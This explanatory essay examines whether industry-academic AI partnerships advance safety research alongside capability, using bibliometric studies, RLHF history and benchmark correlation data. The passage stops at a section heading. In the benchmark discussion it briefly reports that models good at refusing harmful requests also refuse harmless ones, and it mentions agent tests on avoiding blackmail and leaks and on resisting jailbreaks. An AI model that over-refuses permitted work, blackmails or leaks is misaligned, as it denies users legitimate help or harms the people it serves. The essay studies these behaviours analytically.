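# Industry-academic partnerships in AI and whether they advance safety as well as capability

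## What these partnerships are and what has to be shown

An industry-academic partnership in artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which a company and a university share research, money, people, computing power, data or access to models. Universities have students, supervisors and some freedom to work on questions that aren't meant to lead to a product, while companies have most of the money and computing power. AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be*, a 2021 report from a study panel based at Stanford University, compares more than $80 billion of private spending on AI in the United States with roughly $1.5 billion of non-defence federal research money in 2020.

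Supporters of these partnerships argue that they speed up the development of more capable AI, and many people accept that. It is less clear whether they also help make AI safe, and calling them "good for AI research" can hide the difference between the two claims.

### Forms of partnership

The largest partnerships tend to be joint labs, standing research units that a company and a university fund or staff together. IBM promised $240 million over ten years for one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Campus Technology, *MIT and IBM Partner to Establish $240 Million AI Research Lab*, 2017). In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA and KAIST, a South Korean research university, launched another, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as a $300 million collaboration.

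A sponsored project is narrower, with the company paying for research on an agreed subject. The chipmaker AMD is paying for 100 such projects over three years, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and AMD launch dedicated AI and computing research lab*. A gift usually leaves the university more say over the work. The Japanese company TOPPAN is giving the University of Tokyo a 1 billion yen endowment for an AI centre, and the returns will pay for the research, according to News On Japan's *University of Tokyo and TOPPAN Launch AI Innovation Research Center*.

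Many partnerships involve only a co-authored paper, with no institution-wide agreement. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, give the example of a paper on socially responsible algorithms by two researchers at Arizona State University and one at IBM. These three researchers are a mixed team, meaning their paper lists at least one company and one university affiliation.

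Other arrangements centre on individuals. In a dual appointment, someone holds posts in both industry and academia. For example, Jonathan Richard Schwarz heads AI research at the information company Thomson Reuters and is due to become a visiting professor at Imperial College London, according to Ntumba's *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab*. A fellowship supports a researcher instead of a project. NVIDIA's plan to fund at least ten KAIST researchers a year and offer each an internship is much like a fellowship.

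A company can also give credits (free computing time) or access to a model. In 2020, for example, OpenAI let outsiders use its language model GPT-3 without releasing the model itself. A company can also work with many universities at once through a consortium, such as OpenAI's $50 million NextGenAI, described in the University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*.

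Companies usually provide money and computing power in exchange for university research and trained people. The KAIST lab fits this pattern well. NVIDIA expects to contribute $50 million a year in computing power over an initial five years, or $250 million of the $300 million, and it plans to hire outstanding Korean researchers full-time. The lab will also build on NVIDIA's open models. At Imperial, by contrast, the university supplies the computing cluster and supervises more than a dozen PhD students, while Thomson Reuters supplies multi-year funding, research scientists and access to its content as data.

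Companies also gain less tangible benefits, including reputation, which is listed in *Ethical Problems for Research Institutions Collaborating with Commercial Entities* (2025), a statement from ALLEA, the federation of European academies. The statement also warns that sponsors may ask for the right to approve results before publication. A partnership's terms can therefore affect which findings reach people outside it.

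### Capability, safety and robustness research

Capability research is meant to make AI systems perform more tasks or perform them better. Safety research is meant to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Both definitions classify work by its purpose, so they are easy to apply to abstracts but less useful for determining what the work did.

Researchers commonly distinguish safety research from capability research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society. It limits technical safety research to work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This includes methods for assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once in use, and helping society withstand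 failures, but not policy research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into robustness, monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (making models less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing risks from the surrounding organisations and society).

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are unusual or deliberately altered. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat it as part of safety, as do Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report defines robustness as behaving *safely* in a wide range of circumstances, which makes it part of safety by definition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act on their own, distinguishes safety, which is about not causing harm, from robustness, which is about staying reliable in poor conditions. It describes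 robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. This distinction seems right, because a program that writes convincing phishing emails even when its instructions are misspelled is robust but not safe. So robustness papers should not all be counted as safety papers.

A single paper can also be both safety and capability research. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) is about reward modelling, in which a model learns from people's feedback what they want, and developers then train an AI system to score well according to that model. Better reward models make a system less likely to pursue the wrong objective. They also make it better at doing what its users ask, which is most of what makes a product useful. In response to a set of questions about the balance between safety and capabilities, *The Expertise Problem* says that the work was motivated by safety but "may also contribute to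 other capability gains". Whether it counts as safety research alone or as both therefore depends on whether papers are classified by their motives or their effects.

Studies that allow each paper one label have to throw half of this away. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is one of them: its authors had a language model put each of 55,794 conference papers into one of four classes, of which safety is one and general capabilities another. (*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts work on adversarial robustness as safety, but has a separate class for truthfulness and reliability.)

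Test scores have the same problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and finds that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A company can then train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as safety progress. The paper also finds that it is hard to predict which benchmarks avoid this problem, so someone has to measure each benchmark's correlation with capability.

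### Three separate questions

Suppose a company funds a university group for five years, and in that time the group publishes 10 safety papers and 90 capability papers. Suppose also that without the money it would have published 8 safety papers and 50 capability papers. (Nobody can observe this second pair of numbers directly, which is most of the difficulty.)

Did the partnership produce safety research? Yes, ten papers of it.

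The partnership produced only two more papers than the same researchers would have written without it, though the company could truthfully announce ten.

Safety papers rose by 25% and capability papers by 80%, so safety's share of the group's output fell from about 14% to 10%. *Safetywashing* uses the term "differential safety progress" for the advance of safety properties relative to overall capabilities. If paper counts are a fair proxy for progress, safety declined relative to capability in this partnership. But paper counts are a crude proxy, since a single capability paper can matter more than fifty others.

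People disagree about how much the relative measure should count. Those who think danger grows with capability will care mainly about the balance between safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika make improving that balance a central aim and warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. Someone who expects companies to build the capabilities anyway will count the two extra safety papers as a gain. The disagreement is partly about another counterfactual, whether a rival would have published the 40 extra capability results a few months later. If so, the partnership added little capability to the world, and safety's falling share matters less.

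Safety papers need the same scrutiny. If the group produced its two extra papers by hiring a student who would have written them at another university, the field gained no additional papers.

### The selection effect

A simple comparison of researchers with and without company partners can give a badly wrong estimate of what would have happened without the partnerships, because companies choose their partners and academics choose whether to accept.

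In a hypothetical group of 100 academics, fifty write six papers a year and the other fifty write two. Companies mostly pick the more prolific ones to work with, and working with a company doesn't change anyone's output.

| | Prolific (6 papers a year) | Others (2 papers a year) | Average papers a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a company partner | 40 people | 10 people | 5.2 |
| Without one | 10 people | 40 people | 2.8 |

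Academics with industry partners could publish 86% more than others even if the partnerships caused none of the difference, because more productive academics may be more likely to form partnerships. This is a selection effect. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) cites an Italian study in which academics who worked with industry were more productive than others. That gap might reflect a real benefit, selection, or both, and we can't tell which from the raw comparison.

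For safety research, even the direction of the error is uncertain. A raw comparison will make partnerships look better for safety than they are if companies fund groups that already work on safety, and worse than they are if the academics who worry most about AI refuse company money.

Comparing equally prolific academics removes the gap in the table, since the prolific ones write six papers with or without a partnership. But the investigator has to know who is prolific. Past publications let the investigator judge that fairly well, but they are much less useful for predicting who would have turned to safety the next year.

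### How studies assign a paper to a sector

Most figures on partnerships come from bibliometric studies, which count papers, authors, affiliations, funders and citations. Researchers first have to decide which institutions are companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai took 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences, extracted the authors' affiliations, and looked up the institutions in a public registry that sorts organisations into eight types. They treated only the type "Company" as industry. When the lookup missed a name, they used software to resolve it, and they checked the hard cases by hand, which took about 35 hours. They counted a paper as collaborative if it had at least one academic and one company affiliation, and found 1,919 such papers, or 9%.

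This rule classifies every organization that is not a company as academic, including hospitals, government laboratories and nonprofits. That is probably harmless for AI as a whole, but it may not be for safety, because nonprofit institutes publish a good deal of the safety work. A paper by a company and a nonprofit would count as industry-academic even with no university involved.

Missing affiliations can matter more than the rule. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to label AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. Of their 44,832 papers from 2025, 7,441 were labeled mixed and 16,462 unknown. Papers labeled mixed made up 17% of the total, or 26% if the unknowns are excluded. They checked 50 of that year's unknown papers by hand and found that 30% were mixed. Applying that rate to all the unknowns brings the mixed share of the total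 to about 28%.

Fractional counting divides credit for a paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. If a paper has two authors at a company and two at a university, each author carries a quarter of the credit, so the company and the university get half each. If one of the university authors lists the company as a second affiliation, the version that AI100 describes splits that author's quarter equally, with an eighth going to each institution. The company then gets 5/8 of the credit and the university 3/8.

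Whole counting gives the full paper to every institution with an author on it, so the same paper counts once for the company and once for the university. The research-tracking group ETO does this in its *AI safety* tables. A third approach is to credit only the institution that led the work. The choice of method more than doubles Google DeepMind's count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, from 42 safety papers when only the lead institution gets credit to 107 when any affiliation is enough. In its references, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a different rule, marking a paper as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or more than half its authors work at one. The example paper, with two of its four authors at the company, would be marked only if the company had published it.

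None of these rules accounts for funding. If a company pays for a project or donates computing time, but only university staff are listed as authors, the paper counts as purely academic. Acknowledgments sometimes name the funder, but a study that uses only affiliations will miss almost all sponsored projects, gifts and computing credits.

### Which evidence answers which question

Theory can say under what conditions a partnership should help capability, safety or both. It cannot say how often those conditions hold.

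Publication records can show whether mixed teams produce safety research, and how their work divides between safety and capability compared with other teams' work. They are weak evidence of what would have happened without the partnership, for the reasons in the table of 100 academics. Reports from joint labs show in more detail what partnerships have produced, and occasionally they include evidence about the counterfactual too. For example, if an experiment needed access to a company's unreleased model, the university team could hardly have run it alone.

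The best evidence of what researchers would have done without a partnership comes from natural experiments, in which some researchers gain or lose a partner for reasons unrelated to them. AI has few examples of these. Fields with a longer history of company funding, such as medicine, can supply more, but their results may not apply to AI.

Records of grants and access programmes show what companies offered and on what terms. They would be better evidence of what would have happened without that support if funders also tracked the applicants they rejected. Surveys of what researchers would have done without a partner are useful but not very reliable. Surveys and public disputes can also reveal work that a company delayed or discouraged, which publication counts miss.

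Differential progress is the hardest to establish. An investigator needs to measure safety and capability by comparable rules and estimate how each would have advanced without the partnership. A study that counts only safety papers, however carefully, can't compare the two because it doesn't measure capability.

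## The argument that partnerships speed up capability, and when safety would gain too

The capability argument starts with cost, because much AI research now needs more computing power than a university can buy. Companies can supply it, along with data and engineers, while universities contribute ideas, experts in other subjects, and students. Together they can run experiments that neither would run alone. Companies use some of the results in their products and hire some of the students, which gives them a reason to fund more of this work.

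Omaar (2022) makes the policy case in *Industry-University Partnerships to Create AI Universities*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. The report studies one partnership, between NVIDIA and the University of Florida. In 2019 Chris Malachowsky, a founder of NVIDIA and a Florida graduate, offered the university $25 million towards a supercomputer, and NVIDIA matched the gift with $25 million of hardware, software, training and services. The machine has 1,120 of the graphics chips that AI training relies on, and the university began using it in January 2021.

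By then the university had invited its staff to propose uses of AI. It received 133 proposals and gave 20 of them $50,000 each. Its hospitals also had the anonymised records of more than 2 million patients, which NVIDIA lacked. The two partners used these records to train GatorTron, a language model that interprets doctors' notes, in seven days. GatorTron has 8.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 80 times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind. NVIDIA has since released its own version, trained on artificial patient records.

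GatorTron is a good example of the mechanism, but it is only one model. Omaar concedes that there are few consistent measures of how the supercomputer affected the university's research output. It's also hard to separate the company's contribution from the government's, since Florida paid $110 million towards a new data centre and promised $15 million a year for 100 new AI faculty.

The argument has changed little since. University of Florida (2026) reports that the university hired 106 AI-focused faculty from 2020 to 2022, and describes a proposal by Malachowsky for similar computing partnerships in all 50 states. Malachowsky founded a chipmaker, so he has an interest in universities buying more chips. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the directors of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) argue that the most important problems need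 large teams of researchers and software engineers, which only industry has today, and that students learn the necessary skills by working in such teams. They want industry partners, but on open terms, and complain that companies now publish less.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the research wouldn't have happened without the partnership. If the company would have done the same work with its own staff, the partnership only changed where the work was done. Supporters can point out that papers by mixed teams are often highly cited, but that might be because stronger researchers are more likely to join such teams.

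### Would safety gain as well?

Researchers can use a supercomputer for safety experiments as well as capability experiments, so more resources should mean more of both. Supporters also have some reasons specific to safety.

One is access, because a group that can test only old or public models may learn little about the ones that companies are about to release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of misleading capability claims in academic AI evaluations, looks at how papers report the model version they tested and the methods they used to draw out its abilities. A company partner could supply the latest version, but the audit's remedy is a reporting standard, which a university can adopt without a partner.

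Companies also know what people do with AI, and an outside group working from public data could easily work on the wrong problems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training OpenAI's GPT-3 largely on requests that customers had submitted. About 57% of a sample of these requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing, and only 3.5% were for classification. Versions of GPT-3 trained on two public research collections won less than 30% of comparisons against a version trained on example answers to customer-style requests.

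Partnerships can also help safety methods get adopted. A university can publish a good safety method that no company ever uses, whereas a company engineer who helped develop it can put it into a product. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that companies racing to be first may spend too little on safety, because care takes time and money. One remedy they propose is for companies to collaborate on shared research problems. Although they are writing about cooperation between companies, a university could be a convenient neutral place for it.

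Their analysis also supports the sceptics. A company has weak incentives to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. So a company that sets the research agenda will tend to favour work on faults its customers notice, such as invented facts, over work on harms to others. Supporters can answer that company staff care about more than profit, as Askell and colleagues stress, and that invented facts do matter. But a company would probably pay to fix those anyway, so universities are likely to add least on the problems where companies most welcome their help.

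Publication limits are another worry, since the findings a sponsor most wants to withhold may be the ones other developers most need. Without access, researchers wouldn't have these findings, and even a delayed result can lead the sponsor to fix its model. But a withheld result doesn't help fix a competitor's model with the same flaw. A contract that lets the sponsor remove confidential details, but not block the paper, would keep most of the benefit of access.

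Partnerships can also divert researchers. A professor who takes on a company's project has less time for other work, and a student may leave for a product team. Stanford HAI cites reports that Meta offered top researchers $100 million or more to sign, which no university could match. Some of the people who leave will do safety research inside the company, perhaps better than they could have outside. Extra computing power may also make those who stay more productive. Whether these gains make up for the diversion depends on how large each is.

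### An invented example

Suppose a university group writes 100 papers a year, 12 of them on safety, and would carry on doing so without a partner. A partnership raises its output to 120. The table gives the results if safety's share of the papers falls to 8%, stays at 12% or rises to 16%. (The fractions are yearly averages.)

| | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety papers per 100 others | Gap |
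| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No partnership | 12 | 88 | 13.6 | 76 |
| Partnership, 8% safety | 9.6 | 110.4 | 8.7 | 100.8 |
| Partnership, 12% safety | 14.4 | 105.6 | 13.6 | 91.2 |
| Partnership, 16% safety | 19.2 | 100.8 | 19.0 | 81.6 |

If safety's share is 8%, safety is worse off on every measure, even though the group is a fifth more productive. At 12%, the group writes 2.4 more safety papers a year and the ratio of safety papers to other papers stays the same, but the gap between them widens by about 15 papers. At 16%, the group writes 7.2 more safety papers a year and the ratio improves by 40%, though the gap is still wider than before.

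Of the 120 papers, more than the original 12 are about safety if the safety share is above 10%. The ratio of safety to capability papers improves only if that share is above 12%, so at 11% there are more safety papers but the ratio is worse. To keep the gap between the two from growing, half of the 20 extra papers have to be about safety, which brings the safety total to 22, or 18.3% of all papers.

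Which measure to use depends on where the danger comes from. If there is a fixed list of safety problems to solve before some date, the number of safety papers matters most. If every capability paper creates a new problem that needs its own safety paper, the gap between the number of capability papers and safety papers matters. But merging two identical groups doubles the gap, even though nobody has changed what they work on. The ratio of safety papers to capability papers stays the same after such a merger, and it is the closest of the three measures to differential progress. However, the ratio can improve while safety work shrinks if capability work shrinks faster, so it's best to report the number of safety papers beside it.

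(All of this treats "other" papers as capability papers. In a real group many would be neither.)

### Training from human feedback

Safety papers can advance capability, and the table also leaves this out. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

Ouyang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used 31,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

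OpenAI's alignment team ran the project, and some of the gains were clearly relevant to safety. When a task required InstructGPT to stick to a given text, it made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, though it was not significantly less biased on two standard tests. But people also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That is a large commercial gain from a safety team's method. (The method also lowered scores on some standard language tests, a cost known as an "alignment tax". The team removed much of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.)

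In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic thought ChatGPT was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capability, and that RLHF was responsible for most of its success. No university took part in the work, but a partnership that worked on RLHF would have to justify the same side effects.

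Christiano's main answer was that something else would have had much the same effect. He argued that OpenAI could have trained a chatbot on examples of good dialogue, that the underlying models had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that the public would eventually have discovered what language models could do, probably when GPT-4 came out. The critic doubted that example dialogues were a good substitute, and later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently built without RLHF and which the critic considered economically unviable. But the account of how Microsoft trained Sydney was an outsider's guess, which weakens what would otherwise be good evidence for the critic.

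The two moved closer to agreement. The critic explained that the $10 billion was out of a total of $200–500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and worried even more about new companies joining the race.

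These guesses are only about the harm. As for the benefit, Christiano finds one objection to his own work fairly compelling. Most of the research that built on RLHF didn't work well with models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the method and spent the time on something else. If others were about to invent RLHF anyway, the safety team did less harm and less good by inventing it.

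*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that techniques that make AI both safer and more useful would be good on balance, and compares the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Companies would need little persuading to adopt such techniques. But the post also says that robust examples hardly exist yet, and that pushing ahead with capability in the meantime would be unwise.

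### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To calculate this score, it put the test results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most. That sum, used as the capability score, captured about 71% of the variation between models.

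They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if they are reversed. The study counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

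| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
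| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. MT-Bench is an awkward case for RLHF because RLHF trains a model to please people.

Robustness tests differed in how closely their results tracked general capability. More capable image models did much better on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally confusing photographs (a correlation of 97.9%), but not on images that an attacker had altered by tiny calculated amounts (−41.8%). A claim of improved robustness could therefore describe a safety advance or simply a better model, depending on the test.

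Sometimes the formula is the problem. A model is well calibrated if, when it is 70% confident, it's right 70% of the time. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24, which looks much worse, though both are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure using only the first part.

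*Safetywashing* attributes much of the confusion to public relations, the pursuit of grants, and a habit of treating whatever safety teams publish as safety research. A partnership can easily have all these problems, since the company wants to protect its reputation and the academics need grants.

A test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. Comparing two safety methods on the same model largely avoids the problem, although people tend to drop such precautions once a test becomes popular, according to the study. The correlations also can't show that capability caused the higher scores, because developers may give their best models more safety training. Still, if a property improves whenever models get bigger, a university probably adds little by working on it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the study, advises working on problems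 that scale doesn't solve.

Later work supports the warning but shows that safety tests do not all relate to capability in the same way. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues from several universities and Microsoft Research ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. If safety tests are this inconsistent, no single "safety score" can show whether safety is gaining on capability.

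The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Scores on two tests of knowledge had correlations of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when they increased the sample from seven models to 18. The exact figures in *Safetywashing*, which come from 26 models, deserve similar caution.

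Researchers disagree about what a safety test should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. On that view, a more capable model can be more dangerous even if it behaves no worse, so a partnership that improves capability has to improve safeguards too, just to keep the risk from rising.

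That may be achievable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. Partnerships that fund this kind of work have a better chance of improving the ratio than those that only add computing power.

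## Publication records on capability and influence

If partnerships speed up capability research, there should be some sign of it in publication records. Papers list their authors' employers and cite one another, and researchers keep lists of important AI models and who built them. These records cover hundreds of thousands of papers, far more than any other kind of evidence on partnerships. They are fairly good for measuring how often companies and universities publish together and how much attention the results get, but poor for separating the effect of a partnership from the quality of the people in it.

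### How common mixed teams are

Most AI papers with a company author also have a university author. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) matched AI preprints posted up to August 2020 to a public register of research institutions, and found an educational institution on 60% of the papers that involved a company. But companies made up only about 10% of all institutional appearances, counting each institution once per paper, so most university papers had no company on them.

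Later preprints give a higher figure than Klinger and colleagues do. Maganur and Kejriwal found that 78% of papers with a known company author also had an academic author in 2021, and 74% did in 2025. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since Maganur and Kejriwal treat government laboratories as academic and Klinger and colleagues don't.

Mixed papers are a minority of all AI preprints. These figures come from Maganur and Kejriwal. The adjusted share applies the earlier correction for unknown affiliations to every year.

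| Year | AI preprints | Known mixed papers | Mixed share | Adjusted mixed share | Authors per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 12,520 | 2,528 | 20% | 27% | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 3,186 | 22% | 27% | 4.6 |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 4,623 | 21% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 6,412 | 19% | 25% | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 7,441 | 17% | 28% | 5.5 |

The unadjusted share falls at the end, partly because of bad data. The pair found only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000 from December 2025, a month they treat as incomplete. The adjusted share relies on hand checks of only 50 papers a year, so sampling error alone would put the true share for 2025 anywhere from roughly 23% to 33%. There is no clear trend in either direction.

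Yamauchi and Katsurai studied two conferences where only 9% of papers had both industry and academic authors. That share stayed flat from 2010 to 2017, peaked around 2020 and then declined. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba had the most joint papers of any companies, and eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese, so a count based on American partnerships would miss much of this collaboration.

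### Why collaboration can grow and still look rare

Maganur and Kejriwal found nearly three times as many mixed papers in 2025 as in 2021, but total output grew faster still. Teams also got bigger, and a bigger team is more likely to include both sectors by accident. To allow for this they use a Normalized Collaboration Index (NCI), which compares the observed share of mixed papers with the share to expect if authors teamed up at random:

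NCI = observed share of mixed papers ÷ expected share under random mixing

For a paper with k authors, the chance of being mixed under random mixing is

1 − aᵏ − bᵏ

where a is the academic share of all authors and b is the company share. The chance that all k authors are academics is aᵏ, the chance that they all work for companies is bᵏ, and every other combination is mixed. (The published formula has another term, for authors of neither kind. It comes to zero because the two shares are calculated without the unknowns and add up to 1.) The expected share for a month is the average of this chance over all the papers posted that month.

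Suppose 70% of authors are academics and 30% work for companies, which is close to the real proportions in this dataset. A paper with four authors then has a 1 − 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 75% chance of being mixed, and a paper with six authors has an 88% chance. Here are two invented months, a few years apart:

| | Earlier month | Later month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 100 | 200 |
| Authors on each paper | 4 | 6 |
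| Mixed papers | 20 | 44 |
| Observed share | 20% | 22% |
| Expected share | 75% | 88% |
| NCI | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The number of mixed papers more than doubled and their share rose, but the index fell. The index would have stayed level if there had been 47 mixed papers in the later month.

In the real data, the index was typically between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after the adjustment for unknown affiliations. It never reached 1 and showed no lasting rise. Of the three subfields Maganur and Kejriwal examined separately, only human-computer interaction had a rising trend, and it started from the lowest level.

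The paper describes collaboration as "suppressed" and suggests that the cost of computing power is a likely reason, but doesn't test this. An index below 1 means that companies and universities write papers together less often than they would if co-authors were paired at random. Most researchers write with colleagues at their own institution, so papers shared between two universities would presumably also fall well short of that baseline. Showing that there is a special barrier between companies and universities would require comparing how often a university works with companies and how often it works with other universities.

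Academia and industry can study similar things even when they co-author few papers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found that the two sectors' papers on language processing became more alike in content between 2000 and 2022.

### The citation advantage of mixed teams

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared academic, industry and mixed teams at AI conferences from 1995 to 2020. For each year, they identified the 10% of papers with the most citations after five years. Mixed teams were the most likely to have written one of these papers, followed by industry teams and then academic teams. Papers published by industry teams in 2015 were 74% more likely to be in the top 10% than those by academic teams. Mixed teams also ranked first in each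 of five subfields, including robotics and language processing.

Mixed teams are larger and more experienced, though, and either difference could increase citations. Liang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to 149,303 papers to predict the logarithm of each paper's citations after three years, adding controls one step at a time. One control is the h-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each. The figures below show how far each kind of team is above or below the model's overall level.

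| Team | No controls | Adding team size | Adding experience and h-index | Adding field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | 0.263 | 0.207 | 0.163 | 0.156 |
| Industry | 0.038 | −0.005 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Academic | −0.225 | −0.202 | −0.178 | −0.170 |

After controls for team size and field, the mixed teams' figure falls by about 40%, from 0.263 to 0.156. Liang and colleagues write at one point that the mixed teams' advantage "goes away" after these controls, and elsewhere only that it diminished. Their table, which is the better guide, supports the second description. If the logarithms are natural ones, a typical mixed paper had about 63% more citations than a typical academic paper before the controls and about 39% more after them. When citations are counted after five years instead of three, the mixed teams' figure roughly halves, from 0.248 to 0.123.

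About half of the three-year drop came from adding team size as a control, and it isn't obvious that this control belongs there. If a company partner brings extra engineers and the larger team does better work, controlling for team size hides a real benefit of the partnership. But each additional author can also publicise the paper, as Liang and colleagues point out, and citations gained that way have little to do with capability. Both probably happen, so the true figure could be above or below 0.156, even before considering any other problems.

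A mixed paper almost always involves at least two institutions, while an academic paper can come from a single laboratory. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this. Some of the remaining advantage might therefore come from working with any outside institution, whether a company or another university.

In the preprints Klinger and colleagues studied, papers involving a company averaged 26.5 citations and other papers averaged 13.6. After controls for year, topic and the number of institutions, papers involving a company still had about 2.1 times as many citations. (The text describes the last control as the number of institutions, but the table labels it as the number of authors, so it's unclear which they used.) The comparison is evidence that company involvement is associated with more citations, but it doesn't isolate partnerships, because it groups papers by companies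 alone with papers by companies and other institutions.

### Stronger researchers join mixed teams

There is evidence of a selection effect here. Liang and colleagues divided the authors on each kind of team into junior and senior clusters and compared their records at the time of publication.

| | Average h-index, junior | Average h-index, senior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors on academic teams | 3.2 | 23.3 |
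| Academics on mixed teams | 4.8 | 30.9 |

The senior academics on mixed teams had been publishing for less than a year longer than those on academic teams (19.8 years against 19.0), so career length doesn't explain the gap. Some of the seniors on mixed teams may owe part of their h-index to earlier partnerships. But the gap also exists among juniors, and a junior researcher with only four or five papers hasn't had much time to benefit from earlier partnerships.

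The same pattern appears among universities. Klinger and colleagues ranked universities by how often they wrote papers with companies. The top ten, which include Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, averaged 23.4 citations across all their AI papers, compared with 10.3 for universities ranked below 500. These averages include the joint papers, which inflates the gap somewhat. Companies also probably chose universities like Stanford because they were already good at AI, which may explain some of the gap.

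Controlling for the h-index addresses only the part of this that past citations can measure. A company may choose a project because it already looks promising, or a professor may take only the best students into a joint lab, and the controls wouldn't capture either. Klinger and colleagues say that their analysis is descriptive and doesn't identify the causal effect of companies.

### Who leads the paper

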